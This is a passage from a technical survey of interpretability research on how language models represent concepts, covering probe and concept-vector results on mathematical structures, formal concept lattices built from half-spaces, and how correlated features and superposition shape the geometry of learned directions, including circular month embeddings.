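A concept vector may fail to show inclusion because the model lacks the relation or because the vector does not capture it. To tell these explanations apart, Gangloff turned to the closely related question of whether a particular object is an instance of a structure. For example, the integers under addition form an abelian group, where the order of combining two elements does not matter. The symmetric group S₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects, is a group but not abelian.

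Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell from the activation whether a statement such as "x is a c" is true, and always tested it on a structure absent from its training data. The hard cases were false statements about objects that belong to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself, like S₃ for "abelian group". The probe separated these from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The same method scored only 0.20 with word counts instead of activations. The models therefore represent the relation when they process a statement about it.

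The concept vectors measure what a text is about, which for mathematics can differ from what is true. Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did, probably because S₃ is the standard example of a group where order matters, so texts about it often discuss order. The sentences "Z is a field" and "Z is not a field", where Z is the integers, scored about the same.

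Gangloff then built two other directions, again as differences of mean activations. The statement direction is the difference between true and false statements of the form "x is a c". The question direction is the difference between objects that are instances of c and objects that are not, with activations taken at the name of x in questions such as "Is x a c?", before the structure c appears. The table gives the AUC for separating instances from other objects, with ranges across layers.

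| Material and model | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object, 7B | 0.48–0.61 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Texts about the object, 32B | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements, 32B | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions, 7B | 0.45–0.49 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Questions, 32B | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

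A difference of means can therefore partly capture membership if the researcher chooses a suitable token, comparison group and set of texts. On texts about the objects, neither direction was right on more than two of six close comparisons, such as the integers against S₃.

The concept vector therefore misses something about membership that the model represents. The evidence for inclusion is less complete, because Gangloff did not test statements such as "every field is a ring" in the same way. A model could also work out a relation when a statement or question requires it, without storing it in the arrangement of its concept vectors.

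A matrix can represent a one-way relation more naturally than an angle can, because a matrix that maps a child's vector to its parent's need not map the parent's back to the child's. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits matrices that map a child's representation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one. Unlike the method of Park and colleagues, this method can also handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The paper treats recovering and steering a parent concept as weaker evidence than a further causal test of whether editing one relation has effects that fit the rest of the hierarchy.

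## Concept lattices built from half-spaces

Unlike inner products alone, lists of attributes can show which of two concepts includes the other. Mammals have every attribute that all animals share, plus some that other animals lack, which makes "mammal" the narrower concept. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that began in Darmstadt around 1980, builds hierarchies from this idea. Xiong applies it to language models by treating each attribute as a half-space.

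### Four animals and three attributes

Formal concept analysis starts from a table of objects and attributes, known as a formal context.

| | Can fly | Has feathers | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Platypus | no | no | yes |
| Bat | yes | no | no |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with a set of attributes. The attributes must be exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects must be exactly those that have all the attributes. Eagle and penguin form a concept with "has feathers" and "lays eggs", but not with "has feathers" alone, because both also lay eggs. The table contains five concepts.

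| Objects | Attributes they share |
|---|---|
| eagle, penguin, platypus, bat | none |
| eagle, penguin, platypus | lays eggs |
| eagle, bat | can fly |
| eagle, penguin | has feathers, lays eggs |
| eagle | can fly, has feathers, lays eggs |

One concept is narrower than another if its objects are a subset of the other's, or equivalently, if its attributes include all of the other's. The meet of two concepts is the broadest concept below both. The meet of the fliers and the egg layers contains only the eagle, so its attributes include feathers, which neither concept required. The join is the narrowest concept above both. No attribute is common to all the fliers and feathered animals, so their join contains all four animals, including the platypus, which belongs to neither concept. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of members has a meet and a join.

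The table also shows which attributes imply others. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) defines an attribute implication A → B, which holds if every object with all the attributes in A also has all those in B. In this table, "has feathers" implies "lays eggs", and "can fly" and "lays eggs" together imply "has feathers". Adding a row for the housefly would break the second implication and create a sixth concept, so the lattice depends on which objects the researcher lists.

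### A lattice exists for every table

Xiong fills in the table from a model's activations. Each object has a vector v, and each attribute has a direction dᵢ and a threshold τᵢ. The object has the attribute if ⟨dᵢ, v⟩ is at least τᵢ, so a set of attributes corresponds to an intersection of half-spaces. Because real attributes rarely separate this cleanly, Xiong replaces the yes or no with a probability,

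σ(α(⟨dᵢ, v⟩ − τᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and α controls how sharply the probability rises at the boundary. Counting an attribute as present when its probability reaches some level δ produces a yes-or-no table again. It is the same table that one would get by adding ln(δ/(1 − δ))/α to every threshold.

Xiong's existence theorem states that the concepts of this table form a complete lattice. The proof uses the directions and thresholds only to fill in the table. It then applies the standard result that the concepts of any table form a complete lattice, which *Knowledge Cores in Large Formal Contexts* (2020) calls the fundamental theorem of the field. Conversely, *Average Size of Implicational Bases* (2018) notes that every complete lattice has the same structure as the lattice of some table. A table filled in using random directions or coin flips would also produce a complete lattice,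 so the existence of one is not evidence about a language model.

Building a concept lattice doesn't require half-spaces either. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) built lattices from the probabilities that a model assigns to words that could fill the blank in sentences such as "the ___ is an animal that can fly". They also give a simple algorithm that fills in the table by counting how often an object and an attribute occur in the same sentence. The claim specific to a model is that its half-spaces sort the objects correctly, and only experiments can support that.

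The construction also mixes steering and probe vectors. Xiong defines an attribute's direction by its steering effect, but a half-space needs a probe vector. The two vectors coincide under a causal inner product, if one exists. In the experiments, Xiong fits probes but does not test whether adding a probe vector to the activation changes only one attribute.

### One shift for all thresholds

Xiong next simplifies the half-spaces by subtracting one vector c from every object, so that all the boundaries pass through the origin. This leaves the table unchanged if ⟨dᵢ, c⟩ = τᵢ for every attribute. With the directions as the rows of a matrix D, the condition is

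Dc = τ

Linearly independent directions guarantee a solution for any thresholds. This is where the construction uses independence, and the existence theorem does not need it.

Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane, with thresholds 1, 1 and 0. The first two equations force c = (1, 1), but the third requires the coordinates of c to add up to 0, so no shift works. Because the third direction is the sum of the first two, its threshold would have to be the sum of theirs, which is 2. In general, a solution exists exactly when every linear relation among the directions also holds among the thresholds. With 5,000 attributes in 4,096 dimensions there are at least 904 independent relations, and thresholds estimated from data would almost never satisfy them all.

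Independence can also fail with only two attributes, however wide the layer is. "Weighs over 1 kg" and "weighs over 10 kg" could share one direction for weight and differ only in their thresholds. No single shift can move both boundaries to the origin, because that would make the two attributes identical.

The failure in the plane affects what the geometry can express. The following example places five objects and uses "can fly", "can swim" and "can move" as the three attributes.

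| Object | Position | Can fly (x ≥ 1) | Can swim (y ≥ 1) | Can move (x + y ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | (2, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Butterfly | (1.5, 0) | yes | no | yes |
| Trout | (0, 1.5) | no | yes | yes |
| Earthworm | (0.5, 0.5) | no | no | yes |
| Stone | (−1, −1) | no | no | no |

The original boundaries sort all five correctly. If all three boundaries passed through the origin, an object with x and y both negative would also have x + y negative, so no region would fit the earthworm, which moves without flying or swimming. Changing the directions of the boundaries would not help, because three lines through one point always exclude some combination and its exact opposite, and every such pair includes at least one of the five combinations in the table.

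A simple way to remove the separate thresholds is to append a 1 to every object's vector and −τᵢ to every direction. The inner product is then ⟨dᵢ, v⟩ − τᵢ, and all boundaries pass through the origin of a space with one more dimension. This step is optional, since the lattice also exists with separate thresholds. Having more attributes than dimensions is a more persistent problem because it makes some combinations of attributes impossible.

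### Which combinations disappear

The boundaries divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one combination of yes and no answers. Suppose the boundaries are in general position, meaning that they have no coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines meeting at a point other than the origin. With m attributes in d dimensions, the number of regions is

2 · [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)]

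if all boundaries pass through the origin, and

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

if each has its own threshold. C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of m. Three lines in a plane give 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 regions in the first case and 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 in the second, out of eight combinations. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, take the first formula from a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover.

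At width 4,096, with a separate threshold for each attribute, all combinations of 4,096 attributes are available. With 4,097 attributes, one combination is missing. With 8,193, half are missing, and with 10,000, only about one in 10⁷³ remains. That still leaves an enormous number, so which combinations are missing matters more than how many.

Linear relations among the directions determine which combinations are missing. In the example, d₁ + d₂ − d₃ = 0, so for any activation the first two readouts add to the third. If the first two are each at least 1, the third is at least 2 and passes its threshold of 0. "Flies and swims but does not move" is therefore impossible. If every threshold is 0, the same relation also rules out the opposite, "moves but neither flies nor swims".

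In terms of formal concept analysis, the geometry forces the implication "can fly and can swim → can move" on every possible object. This rule is sensible, but a layer with too few dimensions must force some such rules regardless of what the model learned. A researcher who derived rules from the half-spaces might mistake these forced rules for the model's knowledge.

When attributes are in general position, however, a forced rule at width 4,096 involves 4,097 of them. Any smaller set can still occur in every combination, so a shortage of dimensions alone would not rule out something feathered that flies but lays no eggs. It can rule out some complete descriptions, which specify whether each of thousands of attributes is present or absent. Attributes that share a scale, such as the two weights, are not in general position, and just two of them can force a rule.

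### Missing combinations in trained classifiers

Grivas and colleagues looked for missing combinations in classifiers that assign several labels to one input. The classifiers had 8,921 labels for medical notes, 20,000 for biomedical articles and 8,933 for images, with up to 80 active on one input. All boundaries passed through the origin. For each combination of labels in the test data, they used a linear program to search for an activation that would produce it. The table gives the share of combinations for which one existed.

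| Width of the last layer | Medical notes | Biomedical articles | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7% | 9% | 28% |
| 50 | 45% | 65% | 84% |
| 100 | 93% | 99.5% | 99.97% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |

At width 50, one real medical note had a combination of only seven active labels that the classifier could never output. So trained networks do lose combinations that people need. Yet a width of 200 was almost enough for 8,921 labels, because training can arrange the boundaries to keep combinations that occur and lose others. The test covers only combinations in the data, so a new note could still have one that the classifier can't output.

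Grivas and colleagues also show how to choose directions so that every combination of up to k active labels is available in only 2k + 1 dimensions, however many labels there are. Give each label its own angle t and the direction

(1, cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt)

up to scale. The activation's coordinates then act as the coefficients of a wave, and each label's readout is the height of the wave at its angle. To activate k chosen labels, start with a product of k factors 1 − cos(t − tⱼ), one for each chosen angle tⱼ. The product is 0 at the chosen angles and positive elsewhere. Subtracting it from a small enough positive number makes the readout positive for exactly the chosen labels.

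For 100 active labels this takes 201 dimensions, far below the k² that Garg and colleagues require for linear readouts. The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues assume that the activation is a sum of fixed representation vectors, whereas here the encoder may place each combination of labels at any point.

However, the regions can become extremely thin. With enough labels, some were too small for the linear program to find at a precision of 10⁻⁸, so Grivas and colleagues added dimensions with learned directions to make the regions larger. A combination that exists only in a region this thin would not survive the interference or noise in a real activation.

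### An inclusion score that counts repeated attributes

Xiong compares concepts by giving each one a profile of its average inner products with every attribute direction, scaled to length 1. The score for "A is included in B" is a weighted average of σ(πᴬᵢ) over the attributes, where πᴬᵢ and πᴮᵢ are the i-th entries of A's and B's profiles. Attribute i has weight ln(1 + exp(πᴮᵢ)), which is larger for attributes that B has more strongly. A high score should mean that A has the attributes characteristic of B.

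Suppose the only attributes are "lives in water" and "lays eggs". The profiles are (0.71, 0.71) for "fish", (0.71, −0.71) for "dolphin" and (−0.71, 0.71) for "tortoise". Dolphins and tortoises each have one of the two attributes, and both score 0.50 for inclusion in "fish". Adding a third attribute, "swims in water", with the same readouts as "lives in water" changes the scores after rescaling to 0.55 for the dolphin and 0.45 for the tortoise, although it adds no new information about either animal.

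Repeating a column in a yes-or-no table doesn't change the lattice, because the sets of objects stay the same. Repeating an attribute can change the soft score, however. Xiong's animal attributes include "live in sea", "live in water" and "swim in the water", and the directions of such aquatic attributes lie close together. Xiong reasonably takes these clusters as a sign of meaningful structure, but they also mean that aquatic life counts several times in every comparison. Correlation can also distort the fitted directions, which the next section covers.

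Scaling the profiles to length 1 can also make the weights nearly equal. With 100 attributes of equal strength, each entry is 0.1 or −0.1, so σ is always between 0.475 and 0.525. If B has 50 positive entries, its score for inclusion in itself is 0.5018. A concept with 60 positive entries scores higher, at 0.5036, even if it lacks 40 of B's 50 attributes. The score then depends more on how many attributes A has than on whether they match B's. Real profiles are less uniform, which would reduce the effect. A baseline that ignored B and used only the average of A's profile would show how much of the effect remains.

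### The WordNet experiments

Xiong tested the half-spaces on five parts of WordNet in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. To get an object's vector, Xiong averaged the model's last hidden state over the tokens of each name and then over the object's synonyms. GPT-4o proposed the attributes for each domain and labeled which objects had them. Each attribute's direction came from a linear discriminant, which divides the difference between the mean vectors of objects with and without the attribute by the two groups' covariance. The threshold was halfway between the groups' average projections onto that direction.

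The first test compared the half-spaces' classifications with GPT-4o's table, and the second used the inclusion score to predict which concepts fall under which in WordNet. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and chance is about 50%. The results table lists scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B in the order random directions / a baseline from average embeddings / the fitted directions.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for order |
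|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 45 / 64 / 82.5 | 47 / 67 / 77.1 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 47 / 63 / 82.4 | 48 / 64 / 70.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 46 / 68 / 80.1 | 33 / 56 / 75.4 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 49 / 64 / 71.5 | 50 / 59 / 68.3 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 50 / 68 / 75.0 | 50 / 57 / 69.6 |

The best attribute score was 83.2, for Gemma-7B on animals and plants, and the best order score was the 77.1 in the table. The fitted directions beat both baselines except in predicting the order of plants in Mistral-7B, where they scored 57.1 and the average embeddings scored 60.5. The attribute scores are decent evidence that a linear readout recovers many of these properties, but the separation is much less clean than the exact theory assumes.

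The LLaMA and Mistral models have 4,096 dimensions and Gemma-7B has 3,072. The largest set of attributes has 184 members, so even the model with the fewest dimensions has more than 16 for each attribute. All five sets together contain only 596 attributes. Directions fitted to so few attributes will almost certainly be linearly independent, so one shift can absorb all the thresholds and every combination of attributes has a region. The experiments therefore don't cover the case in which the assumption fails. Xiong's comparison of LLaMA-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters is even further from that case, because larger models have more dimensions. One way to test it would be to project the activations onto 50 dimensions before fitting the 100 animal attributes.

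With this many dimensions, the directions must also be scored on objects that were not used to fit them. By Cover's formula, with the roles of points and boundaries exchanged, a half-space in 4,096 dimensions can reproduce nearly any yes-or-no labeling of 7,342 points in general position. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't say how large it was or whether the scores come from other objects. If the scores came from the training objects, they should be highest in the domain with the fewest objects. Events, the smallest domain, instead had the lowest attribute scores in all three models. This suggests that the scores come from other objects, though events may simply be harder. Refitting the discriminant to shuffled labels would settle the question, which the random directions can't do because they weren't fitted to anything.

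The labels are a further weakness. GPT-4o supplied about 2.7 million of them, and Xiong describes no check by people. If GPT-4o and the tested model make the same mistake about an obscure beetle, the mistake counts as a success. The order test is better in this respect because WordNet's hierarchy is independent of GPT-4o, but the hierarchy may not agree with the attribute table. If "bird" has the attribute "can fly" and "penguin" does not, the table places penguins outside birds, and a perfect readout of the table would get WordNet's order wrong.

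The difficulty of the order test depends on the pairs whose correct answer was "no", which Xiong does not describe. Unrelated pairs from distant parts of the hierarchy are easy to reject by similarity alone, as Gangloff found with mathematical structures. Reversed pairs, such as "animal" under "mammal", would test the direction of inclusion.

Xiong also ranked candidates for the meet and join of 200 pairs of concepts in each domain, and the correct answers ranked higher than with either baseline. The examples are less convincing for meets than for joins. The join of "sparrow" and "robin" gives "avian" and "songbird", which cover both. The meets give things similar to the two concepts rather than things that are both at once. The meet of "eagle" and "falcon" gives "eagle", "falcon" and "hawk", and that of "carrot" and "parsnip" includes "radish".

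The printed formula may contribute to this by giving the meet the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute and the join the larger. But a meet has all the attributes of both concepts, so it should take the larger value. In the table of four animals, the fliers have the profile (1, 0, 0) and the feathered egg layers have (0, 1, 1). Their meet is the eagle, (1, 1, 1), but taking the smaller values gives (0, 0, 0), which is the profile of their join. Taking the smaller value is the usual rule for deciding whether an object belongs to both of two sets, but the rule reverses here because the profiles list a concept's attributes.

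## How correlated attributes change the directions that are measured and learned

Attributes that tend to occur together, such as "live in sea" and "swim in the water", may seem to have similar directions because training placed the directions close together. They may also seem similar when the model stores them at right angles, because most texts with one attribute also have the other and the researcher's method mixes them up.

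### How a difference of means mixes attributes

Suppose a model stores attributes 1 and 2 along orthogonal vectors a₁ and a₂ of length 1. Each attribute is present in half of the texts, but attribute 2 is present in 80% of the texts with attribute 1 and in only 20% of those without it. Leaving aside features that are equally common in both groups, the mean activation is a₁ + 0.8a₂ on texts with attribute 1 and 0.2a₂ on the rest. The difference is the concept vector for attribute 1, and the vector for attribute 2 follows in the same way:

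v₁ = a₁ + 0.6a₂  and  v₂ = 0.6a₁ + a₂

The two measured directions have an inner product of 1.2 and each has a squared length of 1.36, so their cosine is 0.88, although the representation vectors have a cosine of 0. If two attributes are equally common and have a correlation of ρ, the cosine is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.2 produces a cosine of 0.38.

The correlated attributes that a direction includes depend on the comparison texts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the comparison group consists of random tokens, few of which name people, the probe can't separate "is a politician" from "is a person". If every example is a person's name, the probe may instead pick up anything political. A difference of means has the same problem. If 5% of the random tokens named people, the "politician" vector would contain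 the "person" vector at 95% of its full strength. The "person" vector would contain much less of the "politician" vector, because few people are politicians.

Weak correlations also matter when there are many of them. Suppose attribute 1 and 100 other attributes all have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and each of the other 100 is present in 55% of the texts with attribute 1 and 45% of those without it. Each adds a tenth of its vector to v₁, but together they add a component as long as a₁, so the cosine between v₁ and a₁ falls to 0.71.

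### What regression and whitening can repair

The simplest correction is to compare only texts that have attribute 2. Among these, the difference between texts with and without attribute 1 is exactly a₁. Regression makes the same correction using all the texts, by fitting each activation as a constant plus one vector for each attribute the text has. In the example, this amounts to subtracting 0.6v₂ from v₁, which leaves 0.64a₁.

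Fitting a linear probe also accounts for the correlation. The best probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹v₁, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations, and in the example this points along a₁. Whitening the activations and then comparing concept vectors gives different results, as the table shows. The last column gives the results with random noise added to the activations. The noise has the same variance along each axis as an attribute produces, and the results assume enough texts to average it out.

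| Vectors for attributes 1 and 2 | Cosine without noise | Cosine with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Concept vectors after whitening | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Best linear probes | 0 | 0.65 |
| Vectors from regression on both attributes | 0 | 0 |

The whitened value of 0.60 is the correlation between the two attributes in the texts. This is no accident. Without noise, and with linearly independent representation vectors, the cosine between two whitened concept vectors always equals the correlation between the concepts, whatever the angle between their representation vectors. It therefore measures the researcher's choice of texts and nothing else. (The causal inner product avoids this particular problem because it uses the covariance of the word vectors.)

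Noise tilts the probes because attribute 2 is useful evidence for attribute 1 when the direct evidence is unreliable. The tilt improves predictions on texts like those used for fitting but worsens them on texts that break the correlation. Xiong's attribute directions come from a linear discriminant, which is a probe of this kind, so the fitting may explain some of the closeness among the aquatic attributes. Multiplying a probe by the covariance matrix, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, does not remove the tilt, because it returns the concept vector v₁ with its full tilt.

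Regression is less sensitive to noise in the activations, but it relies on texts that have exactly one of the two attributes. These make up a fifth of the texts in the example. At a correlation of 0.95 they make up only one in 40, and the variance of the estimated vectors is about ten times what it would be without the correlation. Wrong labels also bias the estimates, and adding more texts does not remove this bias. If 10% of the labels for attribute 1 in the example are wrong, regression assigns part of a₁ to attribute 2, and the cosine between the estimated vectors rises from 0 to 0.27.

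Regression can work even when attributes outnumber dimensions, because it requires only that no attribute's labels be a weighted sum of the others' labels. In the triangle, it would recover all three vectors with their correct cosines of −0.5, even though no set of linear probes could read the three features without interference. But the researcher must label every attribute that correlates with the one under study. With a million features in superposition, most will have no label, and any unlabeled features that correlate with attribute 1 will still contribute to its estimated vector.

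### Simultaneous and alternating interference

Correlation also affects which directions a network learns, because it determines which features the network has to read at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one of two features is present and the network must avoid reading the other as present too. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must tell this apart from one feature at double strength.

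A ReLU can remove alternating interference fairly easily, as in the earlier example of two opposite vectors. Simultaneous interference is harder to remove, because the network has to map a medium readout and a high one to the same value. Simultaneous interference is uncommon when features are rare and independent, which helps superposition. If two such features are each present in 1% of texts, exactly one of them is present in about 2% of texts and both in only 0.01%. But if the second is present in 80% of the texts that contain the first, both are present in 0.8% of texts, 80 times as many.

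The best arrangement can depend on the correlation, even in a single dimension. The two attributes in the example above have a correlation of 0.6. If they have opposite vectors, so that h = z₁ − z₂, a linear readout explains only 20% of each attribute's variance. If they share one vector, so that h = z₁ + z₂, it explains 80%. Without the correlation, both arrangements would explain half. For two features that never occur together, opposite vectors are better, because applying a ReLU recovers both features exactly, while a shared vector leaves it unclear which one is present.

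Elhage and colleagues observed several of these arrangements in 2022, in small networks that compressed a list of feature values and rebuilt it through a ReLU. Features in a correlated pair were always active together, but their strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. With two such pairs in a two-dimensional layer, the members of each pair were at a right angle. With three pairs, this no longer fit, and the networks placed the members of each pair side by side in a hexagon. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

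When features were active more often, the networks merged correlated pairs, keeping one direction for the sum of the two features and discarding the difference between them. No pair merged when features were active on at most 5% of inputs, and all three pairs had merged when features were active on about 25%.

In a larger network, with two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal to each other but overlapped with features from the other group, which occurred independently of them. In such a network, a right angle between two features would suggest that they are correlated, the opposite of the usual reading.

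### Interference that helps

In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, feature strengths were independent, so knowing one feature helped little in predicting the exact value of its partner. Words in text are often correlated. For example, the word "December" in a passage makes "Christmas" considerably more likely. Prieto and colleagues studied such correlations using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring word order. This gave about 1.6 million lists of zeros and ones, which they used to train a network to compress each list and rebuild it.

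Every word i has one vector wᵢ, which serves as both its representation vector and its probe vector. With zᵢ equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, the rebuilt value is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²zᵢ + interference from other words + bᵢ)

where bᵢ is a constant that the network learns. The researchers know every feature in advance, so they can measure the interference exactly.

Suppose two words always appear together and share a vector with a squared length of 0.5. When they are present, each contributes 0.5 to its own readout and 0.5 to the other's, so both readouts equal 1, the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. More generally, if the word lists vary along no more than d directions, a linear network with d dimensions can rebuild them exactly. After the means are subtracted, interference supplies exactly the part of each word's value that its own vector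 leaves out.

This arrangement also needs much shorter vectors. If a network uses ReLUs to filter out interference as noise, each word needs a vector of length about 1, so 10,000 words have a total squared length of about 10,000. Projecting the same words onto 1,000 shared dimensions needs a total of only 1,000. Weight decay, which is common in training and penalizes large weights, therefore favors the shared arrangement.

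In the experiments, networks with 200 dimensions grouped words of similar meaning into clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The science cluster had separate parts for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

Even words that the network represented poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, formed sensible clusters. Their positions reflected which words they appear with in Wikipedia, although the network often failed to recover whether a particular word was present. A cluster of medical terms is therefore poor evidence that a model distinguishes the terms within it.

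Because the network relies on context, it can recover a word poorly when the usual context is missing. It explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of each band member's surname in ordinary passages, but almost none when a word appeared alone. Interference improved the readout of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. Interference from terms such as "barometric" improved the readout of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every passage that contained it. In an unusual context, the network failed to recover "mbar" at all.

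Constructive interference accounts for less than half of what the networks stored. Prieto and colleagues counted the words that a network with 800 dimensions held in superposition, using a recovery threshold of 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. But constructive interference and the nonlinearity can work together on one word. For "Beatles", context raised the readout, and the ReLU with its negative constant prevented a false reading when the context appeared without the word.

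### Where the circles come from

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder explained 98% of their variance, although no two months were orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they plotted the two main directions of variation in the raw word lists, so the network needed to learn only which months appear in the same passages to produce it.

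Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive mathematically why the months form a circle. If the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, then January is associated with February as strongly as June is with July, and each row of the 12 × 12 table of associations is the previous row shifted by one place. The main directions of variation in such a table are waves around the year. The sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year are usually the strongest, and plotting each month by its values on these two waves puts the months on a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

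Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average association at each distance accounted for 87% of the variance among pairs of months. The predicted positions matched the word embeddings with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. Shuffled months score above 0 because the method first rotates the predictions to fit. The same theory predicted the arrangement of chords in Bach's chorales with a cosine of 0.98, but it reached only 0.55 for stars and planets in four old astronomy books. Nava and Wyart's account of hierarchy, described earlier, is closely related but uses distance in a tree instead of a calendar.

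When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, which still link each month to its neighbors. A researcher who wants to rule out shared occurrence therefore has to consider shared contexts as well as direct co-occurrence.

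The circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features with calendar-like correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, networks with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction. In the Wikipedia networks, the months became nearly orthogonal as the layer grew wider, while the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. The correlations were the same at every width, so finding the months nearly orthogonal in a wide layer is not evidence that they are unrelated.

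### Groups of features that share dimensions

Concepts can be close for different reasons, so it helps to know which ones share dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls sharing incidental when unrelated features use the same dimensions to save space, and structural when it reflects a relation in the data, as with weekdays. The paper illustrates its method with "rock", "paper" and "scissors" 120 degrees apart in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" in opposite directions along a third axis.

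A table of cosines for these five vectors shows the two groups clearly only if someone lists the vectors in a convenient order. Ivanov and colleagues instead use the frame operator WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order. The columns of W are the feature vectors. For any unit vector, the operator gives the sum of the squared inner products with all five features. This sum is 1.5 everywhere in the plane of the hand game and 2 along the coin axis. These two values are the operator's eigenvalues, and the plane and the axis are the matching eigenspaces. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so they don't interfere with each other.

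The method also assigns each feature a share of the dimensions, equal to the fourth power of the feature's length divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all features, including itself. Each of the three hand-game features has a share of 1/1.5, or two thirds, and each of the two coin features has a share of one half, so the five shares add up to three, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the shares add up to the number of dimensions, every feature lies within a single eigenspace.

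In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the shares added up to roughly the number of dimensions. But all the features in these runs were equally important, equally rare and unrelated to one another, so the groups meant nothing. The method can therefore identify a group that shares dimensions, but we can't tell from it whether the sharing is incidental or structural. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have confirmed the condition on the shares only in small artificial networks.

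### Curves made of straight directions

A sum of fixed directions can also produce a circle. Suppose a model stores the time of year t as cos t along a₁ and sin t along a₂, with a₁ and a₂ orthogonal. A linear probe can read each value exactly. Both values depend on t, and their squares always add up to 1, so the activations form a circle rather than filling the plane. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, attribute such curves to heavily correlated coefficients. "Dependent" would be more accurate, since the correlation between cos t and sin t is zero over a full year, and a table of correlations would therefore not reveal the circle.

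Mackey and colleagues separate curved components from ordinary features by how the activation moves when each one changes. It moves along an ordinary feature's own vector when that feature gets stronger, but at a right angle to its current position when a date represented on a circle around the origin changes slightly. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can move locally should therefore keep the ordinary features and remove the circle.

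They tested this on a network with 16 dimensions that added numbers modulo 53, as on a 53-hour clock, and also copied eight unrelated values. After the projection, the network still copied the values almost perfectly but added no better than chance. When they kept only the part that the projection removes, addition was intact but copying was badly damaged. This small network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks orthogonal, so the result may not hold for a layer in superposition.

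In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found smooth curves and surfaces in a large language model. They varied ages, temperatures, days and colors in otherwise fixed sentences and examined the activations in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They propose treating an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few such shapes. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the shape is a straight ray.

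### Whether the arrangement carries further meaning

Apollo Research uses a thought experiment to argue that the placement of features matters. In a hypothetical copy of a model's activation space, the same features are active on the same texts, but their vectors are in different places. Apollo Research expects this copy to be less useful to the rest of the model than the original, whereas the two would be equally useful if placement did not matter. It also cites the ordered weekdays described earlier and the rich clusters of real features as evidence.

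The work on co-occurrence weakens this evidence, because compressing lists of words is enough to produce both circles and clusters. Apollo Research partly anticipates this reply. It allows that a description of the activation space might include the correlations between features, but doubts that a huge table of correlations counts as understanding. That doubt now seems misplaced for the months, because a single curve, showing how strongly months are associated at each distance in the calendar, predicts most of their arrangement.

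But the origin of an arrangement does not show whether the model uses it. Prieto and colleagues also found geometry that correlations cannot explain. They trained a network to predict in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no co-occurrence pattern to copy. The network still learned a map. Linear probes for the coordinates, fitted on some of the 1,000 cities, explained 98% of the variance in the positions of others. Keeping only the map's dimensions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

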